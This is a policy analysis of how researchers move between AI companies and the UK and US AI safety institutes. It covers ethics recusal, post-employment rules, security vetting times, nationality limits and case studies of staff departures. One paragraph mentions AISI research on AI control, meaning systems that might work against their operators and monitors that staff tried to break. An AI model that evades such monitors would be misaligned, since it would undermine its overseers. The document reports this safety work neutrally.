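| Task at the centre | Ruth on leave | Ruth after resigning and selling | Professor with no company ties |
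|---|---|---|---|
| Test Larkfield's unreleased model | No | In her first year, only with authorisation if people could reasonably doubt her impartiality | Yes |
| Test a competitor's model | Possibly not | Usually yes | Yes |
| Write a standard for all frontier developers | Probably not | Usually yes | Yes |
| Study the statistics of old public benchmarks | Usually yes | Yes | Yes |
| Build the centre's general computing tools | Yes, unless the choice of tools affects Larkfield | Yes | Yes |

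An agency can waive section 208 in writing if it decides an interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's work. Small holdings in public companies can also qualify for a standing exemption. Neither is likely to help Ruth, because her unvested shares alone are worth $480,000 when her leave begins, more than two years' federal pay.

How much useful work Ruth can do depends on how broadly CAISI defines her recusal. Suppose that staff spend 60 per cent of their time testing models from five developers, split equally among them, 20 per cent on standards for all five, and 20 per cent on general research and tools. If Ruth avoids only tests of Larkfield's models, she misses 12 per cent of the usual work. But OPM asked the Justice Department to assume recusal from "any matter affecting" the home company. On a strict reading, that could also rule out testing competitors' models and working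 on standards, leaving her only the 20 per cent spent on general research and tools.

That 20 per cent could still occupy a good researcher for a year. She could improve the centre's statistics, build software or train permanent staff in methods not tied to any one company. But this would waste much of what the centre wanted her for.

Cui and colleagues make a similar distinction for IPA assignees, finding conflicts more worrying at grant-making bodies than in basic research. Model testing uses methods similar to those of research, but its effects are closer to those of grant-making because it produces judgements about particular organisations.

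Section 205 also bars federal employees from acting as an agent or attorney for someone else before the government in a matter in which the government has a direct interest, even if nobody is paid. Ruth could not, for example, help Larkfield negotiate its testing agreement with CAISI. A professor who spent two days a week at CAISI and the rest in her university laboratory could break the rule by pressing the National Science Foundation to renew the laboratory's grant. She would do better to have a colleague handle any discussions with the foundation during the assignment.

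Under British guidance, which does not divide matters up in this way, the manager who assesses a declaration has to find suitable mitigations, record them and review them if the job changes. This could produce a more sensible outcome for Ruth than section 208, since AISI could let her advise on a general method while keeping her away from individual results. But AISI would have to defend that judgement in public, which another British agency found difficult in 2026.

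### Recusal in the Matt Clifford case

Matt Clifford was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which uses public money to fund high-risk science. He had also advised the Prime Minister on AI and helped build the taskforce that became AISI. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America, and planned to keep the ARIA post under a code of conduct for board members of public bodies. This was not a secondment, because neither organisation had lent him to the other.

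Officials had known about the plan since 31 July, according to McDonald (2026), the science minister's reply to Parliament. In August they agreed that Clifford could stay as chair if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company. The interim head of the department approved the terms.

ARIA had a licence to use Anthropic's technology, so its chair, Matt Clifford, was going to work for one of its suppliers. Anthropic said Clifford had no part in the commercial discussions between the two organisations and no access to them. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* found no evidence that he had acted improperly, and nobody had alleged that he had.

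The arrangement became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called it a clear conflict of interest. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect ARIA's independence, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict could be too serious for recusal to manage.

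Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. This did not satisfy a second committee, the Business and Trade Committee. Its *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asked when Clifford had told ministers, what criteria officials had used, and whether they had considered how the arrangement would look. It also asked the government to publish the assessment and to say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior policy posts and technology companies.

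McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September. He gave the dates and described the safeguards, but did not say whether recusal could ever be insufficient. His letter summarised the August assessment without reproducing it. He maintained that the current safeguards were strong, but had asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts.

He had also agreed that Clifford would remain as chair until 6 November so that ARIA could manage the change. The terms for those two months were stricter than the summary of the August ones. Clifford had to stay out of decisions about the wider AI sector that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on its use of the safeguards and could not agree any partnership with Anthropic while Clifford remained chair.

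Under the ban on partnerships, Clifford's absence from meetings was no longer enough, and ARIA also had to give up possible deals with a leading AI company. ARIA could accept that for two months because it also funds work on the brain and the climate, but AISI could hardly stop testing a leading developer's models for a year just because it had borrowed someone from that company.

Clifford's position was in some ways harder to defend than Ruth's. He led the whole agency, and his new job was to represent Anthropic to governments, whereas she would do technical work and have no duties at Larkfield during her leave. But his public role left him far more to do outside AI than hers would. Recusal may well have kept him out of improper decisions, but it did not persuade Parliament that the arrangement was acceptable. A testing body needs people to trust its results as well as good reasons to think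 them unbiased.

### What she may do afterwards

Section 207 would let Ruth return to Larkfield the day after her federal job ended. It restricts contact with the government on someone else's behalf, and most of its limits leave people free to advise an employer behind the scenes.

The longest restriction is permanent. If Ruth took a personal and substantial part in a matter with specific parties, she could never try to influence the government about that matter for someone else. For example, if she helped negotiate CAISI's testing agreement with one of Larkfield's competitors and later joined the competitor, she could not argue its side in a dispute over that agreement, but she could still work on its models. A two-year version covers matters that were under her official responsibility during her last year in government, even if she did not work on them herself.

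Senior officials, a group that the law defines largely by pay, also have to wait a year before lobbying their old agency on any subject. Ruth might not be senior enough for this. The rule exempts people who contact the agency as part of their job at a university, so a senior professor can return from an IPA assignment more easily than a senior manager can return to a company. The other limits apply to both.

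Ruth could also give CAISI purely scientific or technical information after her return, if she followed a procedure the agency accepted. This exception is useful for safety work because it would let her explain a newly discovered fault in a model, but not argue that CAISI should overlook it.

Congress was stricter with company employees who came to agencies under the lapsed Information Technology Exchange Program. For a year after their assignments, they could not represent anyone else over a contract with their former host agency, or help someone else do so. A similar rule for employees on leave would close part of the gap that section 207 leaves for behind-the-scenes advice, and it would not prevent them from returning to technical jobs.

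Plans for a later job can also limit work during an assignment. Section 208 treats the interests of a prospective employer as the employee's own once negotiations begin. A fixed-term recruit at CAISI who started discussing a job with an AI developer would have to stop testing that developer's models straight away. In a small team, two or three people looking for jobs at the same time could disrupt the testing schedule.

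In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* (2025) control the new job more directly. They apply for two years to senior civil servants and normally for one year to everyone else. Most people need permission only if their government work overlapped with the new employer's interests. A tester at AISI would usually need it, for instance because they had dealt officially with the new employer or seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors.

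The department can approve the job, attach conditions or impose a delay of up to two years from the person's last day of service. Conditions may prohibit lobbying or restrict work on particular parts of the new employer's business. If the person has to wait, the department should try to find them other work, and in some cases it can pay them for the delay. Those payments could be expensive for AISI, whose technical staff earn far more than most civil servants.

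The Cabinet Office goes further in principle in separate guidance. It expects former officials not to work in a sector for which they had regulatory or commercial responsibility, and it recognises that neither conditions nor delay can always deal with commercially sensitive information. But it also treats a return to a former profession as a reason for leniency. This makes sense for a doctor who returns to a hospital after a year in a health ministry, but less so for an engineer who returns to an AI developer after testing its competitors' unreleased models, because the engineer's previous experience would make it easier to use what they had learned.

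The rules list permanent staff, fixed-term staff, civil servants on secondment elsewhere and special advisers, but not people seconded into government. The Civil Service Commission regards those people as civil servants, which is an argument for applying the rules to them. However, the rules concern new employment after leaving the civil service, and a secondee who returns to Larkfield has had the same employer throughout.

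The secondment agreement can set restrictions that apply after the assignment. The Welsh Government requires managers to supply any special conditions about later jobs and conflicts for the agreement, and gives secondees the principles of the Business Appointment Rules before they sign. AISI could likewise use the agreement to bar a returning secondee from working on particular products or commercial negotiations for six months. Larkfield would also have to sign, so it could not later complain that it had not known about the restriction.

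The Civil Service Commission began advising on the most senior departures on 13 October 2025 (Stuart, 2025, *Advising on exits*). It covers civil servants in the top two pay bands and special advisers at an equivalent level (Civil Service Commission, *Business Appointment Rules*). The Prime Minister makes the final decision for most of these civil servants. Few people who test models for AISI will hold such senior posts, so departments will continue to decide nearly all their cases.

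The Commission has started to check how departments use that power. In April 2026 it opened a review of how the rules apply to the most senior officials and began its first audit of decisions at lower grades (Markson, 2026, *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*). The audit will probably matter more to AISI because it covers the grades at which technical staff leave.

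Earlier decisions by DSIT, AISI's former parent department, were fairly lenient. Its *business appointment rules advice 2025* (2026) covers three people who went to companies with a strong interest in AI policy or government technology.

| Government post | New employer | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Head of AI engineering | Anthropic, the day after leaving | No use of privileged information, no commercial discussions involving Anthropic before leaving |
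| Deputy director for international AI policy | Anthropic, 18 days after leaving | Immediate recusal from live policy, no contact with the government for three months, limited one-year lobbying ban |
| Director for AI policy | Nscale, a computing company | Immediate recusal from live policy, one-year lobbying ban |

None of the three decisions imposed a waiting period before the person could start. The deputy director's lobbying ban covered policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular, along with funding and contracts, but expressly allowed her to work on the company's existing agreement with the government. These conditions are reasonable for an official who mostly knows about policy, which soon becomes public. They would do less to protect a competitor's technical secrets, because it is hard to tell whether an engineer's idea came from testing the competitor's model.

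DSIT relied heavily on standard wording. One published decision, for a person who moved to a university group, still contained the placeholder "[Insert Company Name]". Departments publish these summaries only for senior civil servants, so an AISI engineer below that level could join a developer whose models they had tested without the conditions becoming public.

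## Security clearance, nationality and access to secrets

A temporary researcher at a safety institute may need a security clearance, because some of the tests that AISI and CAISI run for dangerous capabilities may draw on secret intelligence. Getting one can take up months of a one-year assignment, and a clearance does little to protect one AI company's secrets from another company's employee.

### British vetting levels and times

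In Britain, the department responsible for a post decides how much vetting the post needs. The table, based on the government's guide *National security vetting* (2024), shows the four levels a visiting researcher is most likely to meet. The residence periods come from AISI's careers page.

| Level | What the checks cover | What it gives access to | UK residence usually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
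| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, employment history, recent or serious convictions | Ordinary government information | No set period, but it can affect the checks |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | BPSS plus a security questionnaire, employer's records, all convictions and MI5's records | Sites at risk, public figures at risk, information useful to terrorists | 2 years |
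| Security Check (SC) | All of the above plus credit and financial history | Regular access to SECRET material, occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | 2 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | All of the above plus a full review of finances, a long interview and enquiries with referees | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | 10 years |

The employer carries out the baseline check, which can take weeks but may be quicker. The other three checks are forms of national security vetting, which UK Security Vetting, a Cabinet Office unit, handles for most of government. According to its guide for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, interviews usually last about three hours. A DV interview covers loyalty, family, money, past drug use, foreign travel and general political views.

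The government does not publish current clearance times. The best official figures are the targets in the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), which were to finish 85 per cent of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85 per cent of DV cases within 95. UK Security Vetting was missing them badly in 2022–23, when 72 per cent of SC clearances took longer than 25 days.

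Vetting performance has apparently recovered. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025) that the service was consistently meeting its targets. But when a member asked for the average time at each clearance level, he gave no figures in his answer, *Vetting* (2025). He wrote in *Defence* (2026) that detailed data could harm national security.

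Clearance times vary a lot between individual cases. The Home Office's *How long will it take to process my security clearance application?* gives 38 calendar days for 75 per cent of clearances, without separating the levels. The Institute for Government's *Government security vetting* says that developed vetting (DV) can take over six months.

AISI sets its requirements job by job, and some jobs need no national security vetting. In July 2026, AISI's advert for a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, who would help protect the institute's systems, required the baseline check and stated a strong preference for people eligible for CTC. This post also needed SC, for which candidates should normally have lived in Britain for five years. AISI's careers page suggests two years for the same clearance, so candidates should check the advert for the post they want.

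### American vetting levels and times

American agencies distinguish public-trust posts from posts that need a security clearance. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) defines an ordinary public-trust post as one whose holder could, by abusing the position, damage public trust in the government but not national security. Secret and Top Secret clearances are for people who handle classified material.

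Applicants at all three levels fill in a questionnaire about their past, and investigators compare the answers with criminal, credit and other records. For Top Secret, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them.

The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, publishes quarterly processing times for moderate-risk national security cases, which include Secret clearances, and high-risk cases, which include Top Secret. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives averages of 85 days for moderate-risk cases and 148 days for high-risk cases in the first three months of 2026, down from 122 and 206 days a year earlier. These averages run from the first paperwork to the final decision and exclude the slowest tenth of cases. The council gives no separate time for public-trust checks.

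Employees of defence contractors wait much longer. ClearanceJobs, a trade site, reported official 2026 averages of 197 days for Secret clearance and 243 for Top Secret. These figures count every case, which explains part of the difference. Deciding the case after the investigation finished took more than half of the time.

None of these numbers is very reliable. GAO has reported that the government's data on clearance times are too unreliable for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to oversee the process properly.

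CAISI's clearance requirements are harder to establish. An advert for a technical post on its Frontier Assessment team, which evaluates AI for threats to national security, listed suitability for federal employment, a drug test and a confidential financial disclosure among its conditions. NIST's December 2025 call for experts mentioned the centre's close ties with the intelligence community but no clearance level. Much of CAISI's testing is unclassified, so a visiting researcher could probably do useful work there without a clearance, but would probably need one for joint work with the intelligence agencies.

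### Nationality rules at AISI and CAISI

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. For other jobs, candidates must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship, settled status for EU citizens or indefinite leave to remain. According to UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained*, vetting takes account of nationality and time spent abroad, although government now reserves relatively few posts for British nationals.

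The residence periods restrict foreign recruits more than the nationality rules do. Suppose an engineer moves from San Francisco to London for one of AISI's 24-month appointments. She could start straight away if her job needed only the baseline check. But she would normally become eligible for CTC or SC only after two years, when her appointment ended. If the job needed five years' residence, she could not qualify during the appointment. AISI can therefore recruit worldwide for its open research, but only from a much smaller group for its most sensitive work.

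CAISI has less freedom to take on foreign scientists. Its December call did not mention citizenship, but annual spending laws stop most federal agencies from paying noncitizens, which makes it hard for a foreign scientist to get an ordinary salaried post. Security clearances also generally go only to American citizens. A foreign scientist's most realistic route is to come as a guest researcher, paid by someone else, and work on unclassified projects.

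### NIST's limits on foreign guest researchers

In early 2026 NIST managers told foreign researchers about a new time limit, which the agency's acting director later said did not exist. Scientists had heard about the limit as early as January, according to Physics Today. On 4 February James Kushmerick, who directs NIST's Physical Measurement Laboratory, confirmed to staff in Boulder, Colorado, that noncitizens could stay for no more than three years, including time they had already spent there. Researchers understood that the limit covered even permanent US residents.

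Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) reported that graduate students and postdocs would get two-year agreements and could apply for one more year. The acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to approve every agreement personally.

NIST planned to review existing agreements in order of the risk it assigned to each country. It would start with people from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela in late March and finish with those from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand by the end of the year. NIST brought some researchers' end dates forward to 31 March before it had put anything in writing.

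On 6 March Burkhardt told NIST's researchers by email that there was no explicit ban on any nationality and no mandated limit on how long an associate could stay. Within days, Boulder Reporting Lab found that NIST had stopped shortening agreements but had not restored those it had shortened. Burkhardt also wrote that the agency was reviewing its research security rules, so the limits could return in some form.

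Even the strict version would have allowed a one-year visit. It would have hurt doctoral students most, because their projects at NIST can take five to seven years. Uncertainty was the bigger obstacle to a short visit. A scientist from AISI who wanted to spend 2026 at CAISI would have needed the acting director's approval, and might have moved to Washington before learning that the end date had changed. Some foreign researchers were planning to leave even after the email.

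### How much of a 12-month assignment is left

The table shows how much of a 365-day assignment would be left for classified work if the host started the clearance on the first day.

| Clearance | Days to obtain it | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| UK SC, at the target | 25 | 340 |
| UK DV, at the target | 95 | 270 |
| UK DV, slow case | About 180 | About 185 |
| US Secret, average of fastest 90 per cent | 85 | 280 |
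| US Top Secret, average of fastest 90 per cent | 148 | 217 |
| US Secret, average for contractors | 197 | 168 |
| US Top Secret, average for contractors | 243 | 122 |

Ruth, the Larkfield researcher from the earlier example, starts at CAISI on 1 January 2027. If she needed a Top Secret clearance and CAISI requested it that day, she would get it on 29 May at the 148-day average, and would lose about 40 per cent of the time she could have spent on classified work. At the average for contractors, she would have only four months of her assignment left when the clearance came through. For her to have it on her first day, CAISI would have to request it by 6 August 2026, assuming the 148-day average.

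The 148-day wait is easier to accept for a longer appointment. It equals about 20 per cent of a two-year assignment and 10 per cent of a four-year one, the longest CAISI's advert allows without another competition. This weakens the case for many short visits, at least for classified work, because up-to-date knowledge of a company's methods is of little use to CAISI if the person who has it cannot access that work.

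Ruth could still begin other work much sooner. About 80 per cent of people going through federal vetting can start work after a preliminary determination, an early decision based on their forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks. In the spring of 2026 these decisions took 11 to 24 days on average, depending on the level of risk, though many agencies did not report their figures. A preliminary determination is not a clearance, but an agency can separately grant interim access to classified material while the investigation continues. A host with urgent work should ask about this before the assignment begins.

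Britain has a narrower exception, which lets someone with only the baseline check see SECRET material under supervision if the security team authorises it in writing. That could help a visitor who needs to see a single document or attend one meeting, but a cleared colleague would have to spend time supervising.

UK Security Vetting advises people not to leave their current job until their clearance comes through and they have a start date. A secondee can easily do this, because they keep working for the home organisation while they wait. An engineer who must resign from an AI company to take a fixed-term post at AISI risks more by giving notice early, because the government can refuse clearance.

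The clearance also belongs to the sponsoring organisation, not the researcher. Someone who returns to an AI company therefore can't automatically keep it for the next assignment, although another department may be able to transfer an existing clearance.

### Rival companies' unreleased models

A visitor with security clearance can still be the wrong person to see a particular model. Vetting checks for disloyalty to the country, dishonesty, and debts or private matters that someone could use for blackmail. An engineer could pass every check and still tell their employer about a competitor's next product.

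Both institutes test models before release, so a visitor from Larkfield might learn when a competitor planned to launch, how well its model wrote software, or which attacks defeated its safeguards. Launch dates and test scores lose most of their commercial value once the model is public, but a way round the safeguards could stay useful for much longer.

The simplest protection is to give people access only to what they need. AISI's July advert describes work on staff identities, encryption keys and the separation of computing environments. With controls like these, an institute could keep each developer's model in a separate environment and give Ruth an account only for the projects she had joined. Logs would show if she had opened anything else. Limiting access works less well for engineers who maintain the shared platform, because they often need broad access to fix it. A company visitor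 should therefore not have that job.

Separate teams would also limit what people learn in meetings and in the office. But suppose an institute has ten testers and assigns two to each of five developers. If one tester is ill, the other must work alone, and nobody on these teams can compare the five models. Comparison is one of the most useful things a government institute can do, because no developer can see all its competitors' unreleased systems. The institute would therefore need a few people with access to everything, ideally permanent staff with no company ties.

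Confidentiality duties have to cover what a visitor remembers after leaving. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authority, trade secrets they learn through their work, and British departments can attach similar conditions to a later job. But Ruth could help Larkfield without disclosing a document, such as by suggesting her team drop an approach she had seen fail elsewhere. Only a limit on her later projects, written into the assignment agreement, would reduce that risk.

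It is unclear how far AISI and CAISI combine these safeguards. AISI's advert does not explain how the institute decides which staff can see which company's model, nor does CAISI's December call explain how the centre would keep a visitor from one developer away from another's system. The institutes' agreements with developers may settle this. If they do not, developers have good reason to ask how access is controlled. A developer could withhold its next model if a secondee leaked the last one.

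## How assignments at the safety institutes worked out

Few people have written publicly about working at AISI or CAISI, and most who have were senior staff who had given up their previous jobs. No AI company is confirmed to have lent an employee to either institute, so nobody can yet say how such loans, which carry the most serious conflicts of interest, would work in practice.

The table lists the best-documented moves. Conrad Stosz was on a temporary assignment and Adam Beaumont on something close to one, but both came from elsewhere in government. Christopher Summerfield may have been on secondment from Oxford. The other five were ordinary staff or directors, so their cases show only the conditions someone on a temporary assignment would face.

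| Person and institute | Came from | Terms | Time in the role | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conrad Stosz, CAISI | White House budget office | Temporary assignment within government | About 4 months | Stayed permanently |
| Adam Beaumont, AISI | GCHQ | Interim director | About 11 months | Back to GCHQ |
| Christopher Summerfield, AISI | University of Oxford | Kept his Oxford posts | At least 2 years | Still listed in mid-2026 |
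| Geoffrey Irving, AISI | Google DeepMind | Left DeepMind to join | About 2 years | Founding a research nonprofit |
| Jade Leung, AISI | OpenAI, earlier in her career | Full-time post | Until September 2026 | Vice-chair, part-time fellow at Stanford |
| Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI | Biden administration | Director | About 1 year | Anthropic |
| Collin Burns, CAISI | Anthropic | Chosen as director after leaving Anthropic | 4 days | Not public |
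| Chris Fall, CAISI | MITRE, a research nonprofit | Director, on terms the department later called temporary | 3 months | Not public |

People who describe their own experience are not a representative sample. Irving used his account to invite readers to apply for his job, and Beaumont was running AISI when he praised its staff. Someone who had a bad year, or who now works for a company that AISI tests, has less reason to publish anything. The two former officials who told the Associated Press about CAISI in November 2026 insisted on anonymity because they feared repercussions for current staff.

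### Working at AISI

AISI inherited researchers such as Yarin Gal from the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Irving agreed to join a month after the institute opened. According to *Reflections on AISI*, he spent the four months before his formal start on family travel, exploring London and a mathematical project. His case shows that a new institute could quickly persuade a senior researcher to join, but the four-month gap doesn't show how long the civil service needed to process one.

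Irving had never worked in government before joining AISI. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that people often asked him about the move because they were considering something similar. Many did make a similar move. AISI had more than 100 technical staff by the end of March 2026 and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its then parent department, DSIT (2026). Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the team had "direct experience of the frontiers of AI".

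In Irving's first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. A visitor on a short assignment could give similar help if a decision happened to be pending when they arrived.

His later work would have been harder to fit into a year. At first he spent about 80 per cent of his advisory time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He spent the rest on topics ranging from statistics to forecasts of AI progress. Over two years the balance reversed, and he came to spend 80 per cent of his time advising most of AISI's research teams and 20 per cent on alignment. Someone who left after 12 months might have gone just as colleagues across the institute were learning how to use their advice.

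AISI also worked on AI control, which means limiting the harm a system could do even if it were working against its operators. When the research began, no developer had such defences, so AISI's staff simulated them and then tried to break them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. Irving welcomes this but does not claim that AISI caused it.

He says less about the difficulties, mentioning friction with the rest of government but giving no examples. He thinks this friction has eased because officials gave AISI more freedom as it produced results. He also writes that much of AISI's influence on policy happens behind the scenes, which outsiders have to take on trust.

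The evidence for AISI's technical work is better. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found. Companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, although they may want to show that they cooperate with governments.

### How long AISI's staff stayed and where they went

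AISI lost much of its senior leadership in 2026. Beaumont returned to GCHQ after about 11 months. Leung gave up her full-time roles because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office, and Irving decided to leave for family reasons. None of the three left AISI for an AI company.

Leung and Irving both planned to keep advising AISI, so the institute would not lose all their knowledge at once. A returning secondee could do the same for a few months, if the home organisation agreed. One complication is that AISI funds outside research, so it would have to keep Irving out of any decision about a grant to his new nonprofit.

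Three senior departures are weak evidence about the staff as a whole. In the annual report, DSIT's permanent secretary gave AISI's headcount but not the number of people who had left, and headcount can stay stable even when many people leave. If AISI kept 100 technical staff and each stayed for 24 months, the usual term for its senior temporary appointments, it would have to replace about 50 people a year.

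During 2025–26, DSIT raised its rating of the likelihood that it would fail to build enough digital skills from "possible" to "likely", though it lowered the expected impact from high to medium. It said recruitment was still going well. This assessment covered the whole department, including large teams that build government websites and apps, so it is only a rough guide to AISI.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them, but their main concern is AISI's reliance on developers' goodwill for testing, rather than its turnover. They want AISI to do more work that needs no early access to models, such as helping British testing firms and researching ways to trace what AI agents do. This could hurt retention, because some people accept lower pay at AISI partly to study models that nobody else outside the companies has seen,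 and they might leave if AISI did less of that work. It could also help retention, because a broader programme would give staff something to do if the companies withheld their models again.

In a review of its first year, AISI also described working with industry, academics and other governments to set specific thresholds for what counts as dangerous. Consulting companies is hard to avoid because they know the technology best, but it gives them some say over the standards AISI applies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, wrote that AISI was treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. None of these writers accuses a particular recruit of favouring a former employer.

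### Conrad Stosz's temporary assignment

Stosz was director of AI at the White House Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies spend money and use technology. In April 2024 he began a temporary assignment at the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Four months later he announced that he had moved there permanently as head of policy, MeriTalk reported.

He arrived about two months after the institute's leaders and just before it published its first strategy in May. He had helped shape the executive order behind the institute and the government's rules for how agencies use AI. A new office inside a large department could use someone who already knew how those rules worked and the people who had written them.

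The assignment succeeded as a trial for both sides before they committed themselves, but the budget office lost its AI director. A university that lends a professor under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act runs less risk of losing them, because OPM tells agencies not to offer assignees permanent posts.

Stosz's case is a poor guide to borrowing staff from companies. He had spent more than six years in industry, but his home organisation was part of the government. It sold no AI models that he would have had to avoid, and it had no shares to offer him.

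### The removal of Collin Burns

Kelly announced her departure from the US institute in February 2025, weeks after President Trump took office. NIST also had no permanent director at the time, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the renamed centre. He was gone within days, and officials and journalists have given different explanations for his departure.

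Commerce Department officials told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose Fall instead. They thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but gave no reason for the choice. The article, Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, originally reported that Burns would leave CAISI, which suggests that he had already joined.

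Other accounts described a dismissal. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, reported that unnamed administration officials complained that nobody had told them about Burns's appointment. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer wrote that the White House stepped in four days into his tenure, partly because of hostility towards Anthropic.

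These accounts are partly compatible. Burns could have been both in post and in onboarding, because a person four days into a federal job is often still completing the paperwork. Officials who had not heard about the appointment could also have discovered his former employer only after he started. The accounts conflict over who made the decision and why.

The Commerce Department's account seems incomplete, given the White House's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply chain risk. Burns's time at Anthropic likely counted against him. Poor coordination probably contributed too, because the White House could have objected before he started if it had known about him.

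Burns was not on a temporary assignment, and none of these accounts gives a financial conflict of interest as the reason for his removal. Someone who resigns from a company and sells its shares can satisfy the ethics rules, but others can still object to their having worked there.

His case also shows an advantage of leave unrelated to shares. An engineer on leave who lost a government post after four days could usually return to the old job, while one who had resigned would have to ask for it back. The continuing tie to the company worries ethics officials, but it also protects people who risk the move. Few frontier researchers would give up a company job for a government one they thought might end in a week.

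### Chris Fall and the reports of November 2026

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE. Neither job tied him to an AI developer, but he left after only three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July. A department official then told Axios (*Scoop*) that the appointment was always supposed to be temporary.

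That may be true, but the department did not present it that way in April, when its statement to the Daily Signal called Fall the "next Director" and mentioned no end date. If the post was a stopgap, officials should have said so when they filled it, because companies and other institutes needed to know how long they would be dealing with him.

A third version came from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP. He wrote to the Commerce Secretary that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Elsewhere in the letter, he wrote only that Fall had resigned. The evidence that Fall was forced out is much weaker than the evidence that Burns was.

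In July the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Nearly 16 weeks later, in November, ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent head. Arvind Raman was running CAISI as well as NIST, an agency with thousands of staff that he had directed since 30 June.

The same report covered CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Her organisation has placed experts in government, so it has an interest in keeping those posts attractive, but the worry is reasonable, because a professor on an IPA assignment could have a NIST supervisor named in the agreement while the White House set the priorities.

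Restrictions on publishing could affect a visitor's work more directly. According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, though its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI still appeared in July. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had directed it in the AI Action Plan to study them and publish as appropriate. The academics CAISI invited in December 2025 could not have known that publishing would be restricted six months later.

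### Speed, authority, past employers and lost knowledge

How quickly people started mattered less in these cases than the institutes' hiring reforms might suggest. Stosz could start quickly because he already worked for the government, and AISI got useful advice from Irving within days of his arrival. Burns also took up his post, but apparently without the support of people who could remove him. A longer process that included the White House might have spared him the move. These are all senior people, though, and slow hiring may do more harm at junior levels, where a candidate with several offers can take another one.

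The two institutes differed more in authority than in the skill of their staff. Transformer reported that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Yet CAISI had only a peripheral part in the government's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Its staff had apparently tested the model days earlier, and Fall had received a technical briefing. The decision depended mostly on people with access to the President, including the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

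AISI cannot compel companies or ministers either, but its leaders had better connections. Those it listed included Beaumont, from GCHQ, and Leung, who was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. According to Transformer, the British institute had more influence across government, partly because it worked closely with regulators and the national cyber security agency. Funding may also explain some of the difference. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, even counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan, while AISI had almost six times as much. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the publication may want a stronger CAISI.

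A visitor's authority would probably depend on whoever had invited them, and that person could leave first. The White House advisers changed too. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that David Sacks had moved to an advisory council earlier in the year and that his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of the month. An assignee whose influence depended on either of them would have had to rebuild it halfway through the year.

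Having worked at an AI company did not by itself disqualify someone. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026, months after Burns's removal. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but reporters attributed the objection to Burns's ties to Anthropic. In Britain, Irving and Leung rose to two of AISI's most senior posts after working at leading developers. The risk of removal therefore seems to depend on which company a person comes from, how prominent the post is and who is in power.

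Those things can change before an assignment ends. By early May, Goldman quoted Trump as saying that Anthropic was "shaping up". Moves from government to a company can also make later moves in the other direction harder. Goldman suggests that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials, including Kelly, may have damaged its relations with Trump's advisers. If so, those hires could have hurt a researcher who had no part in them.

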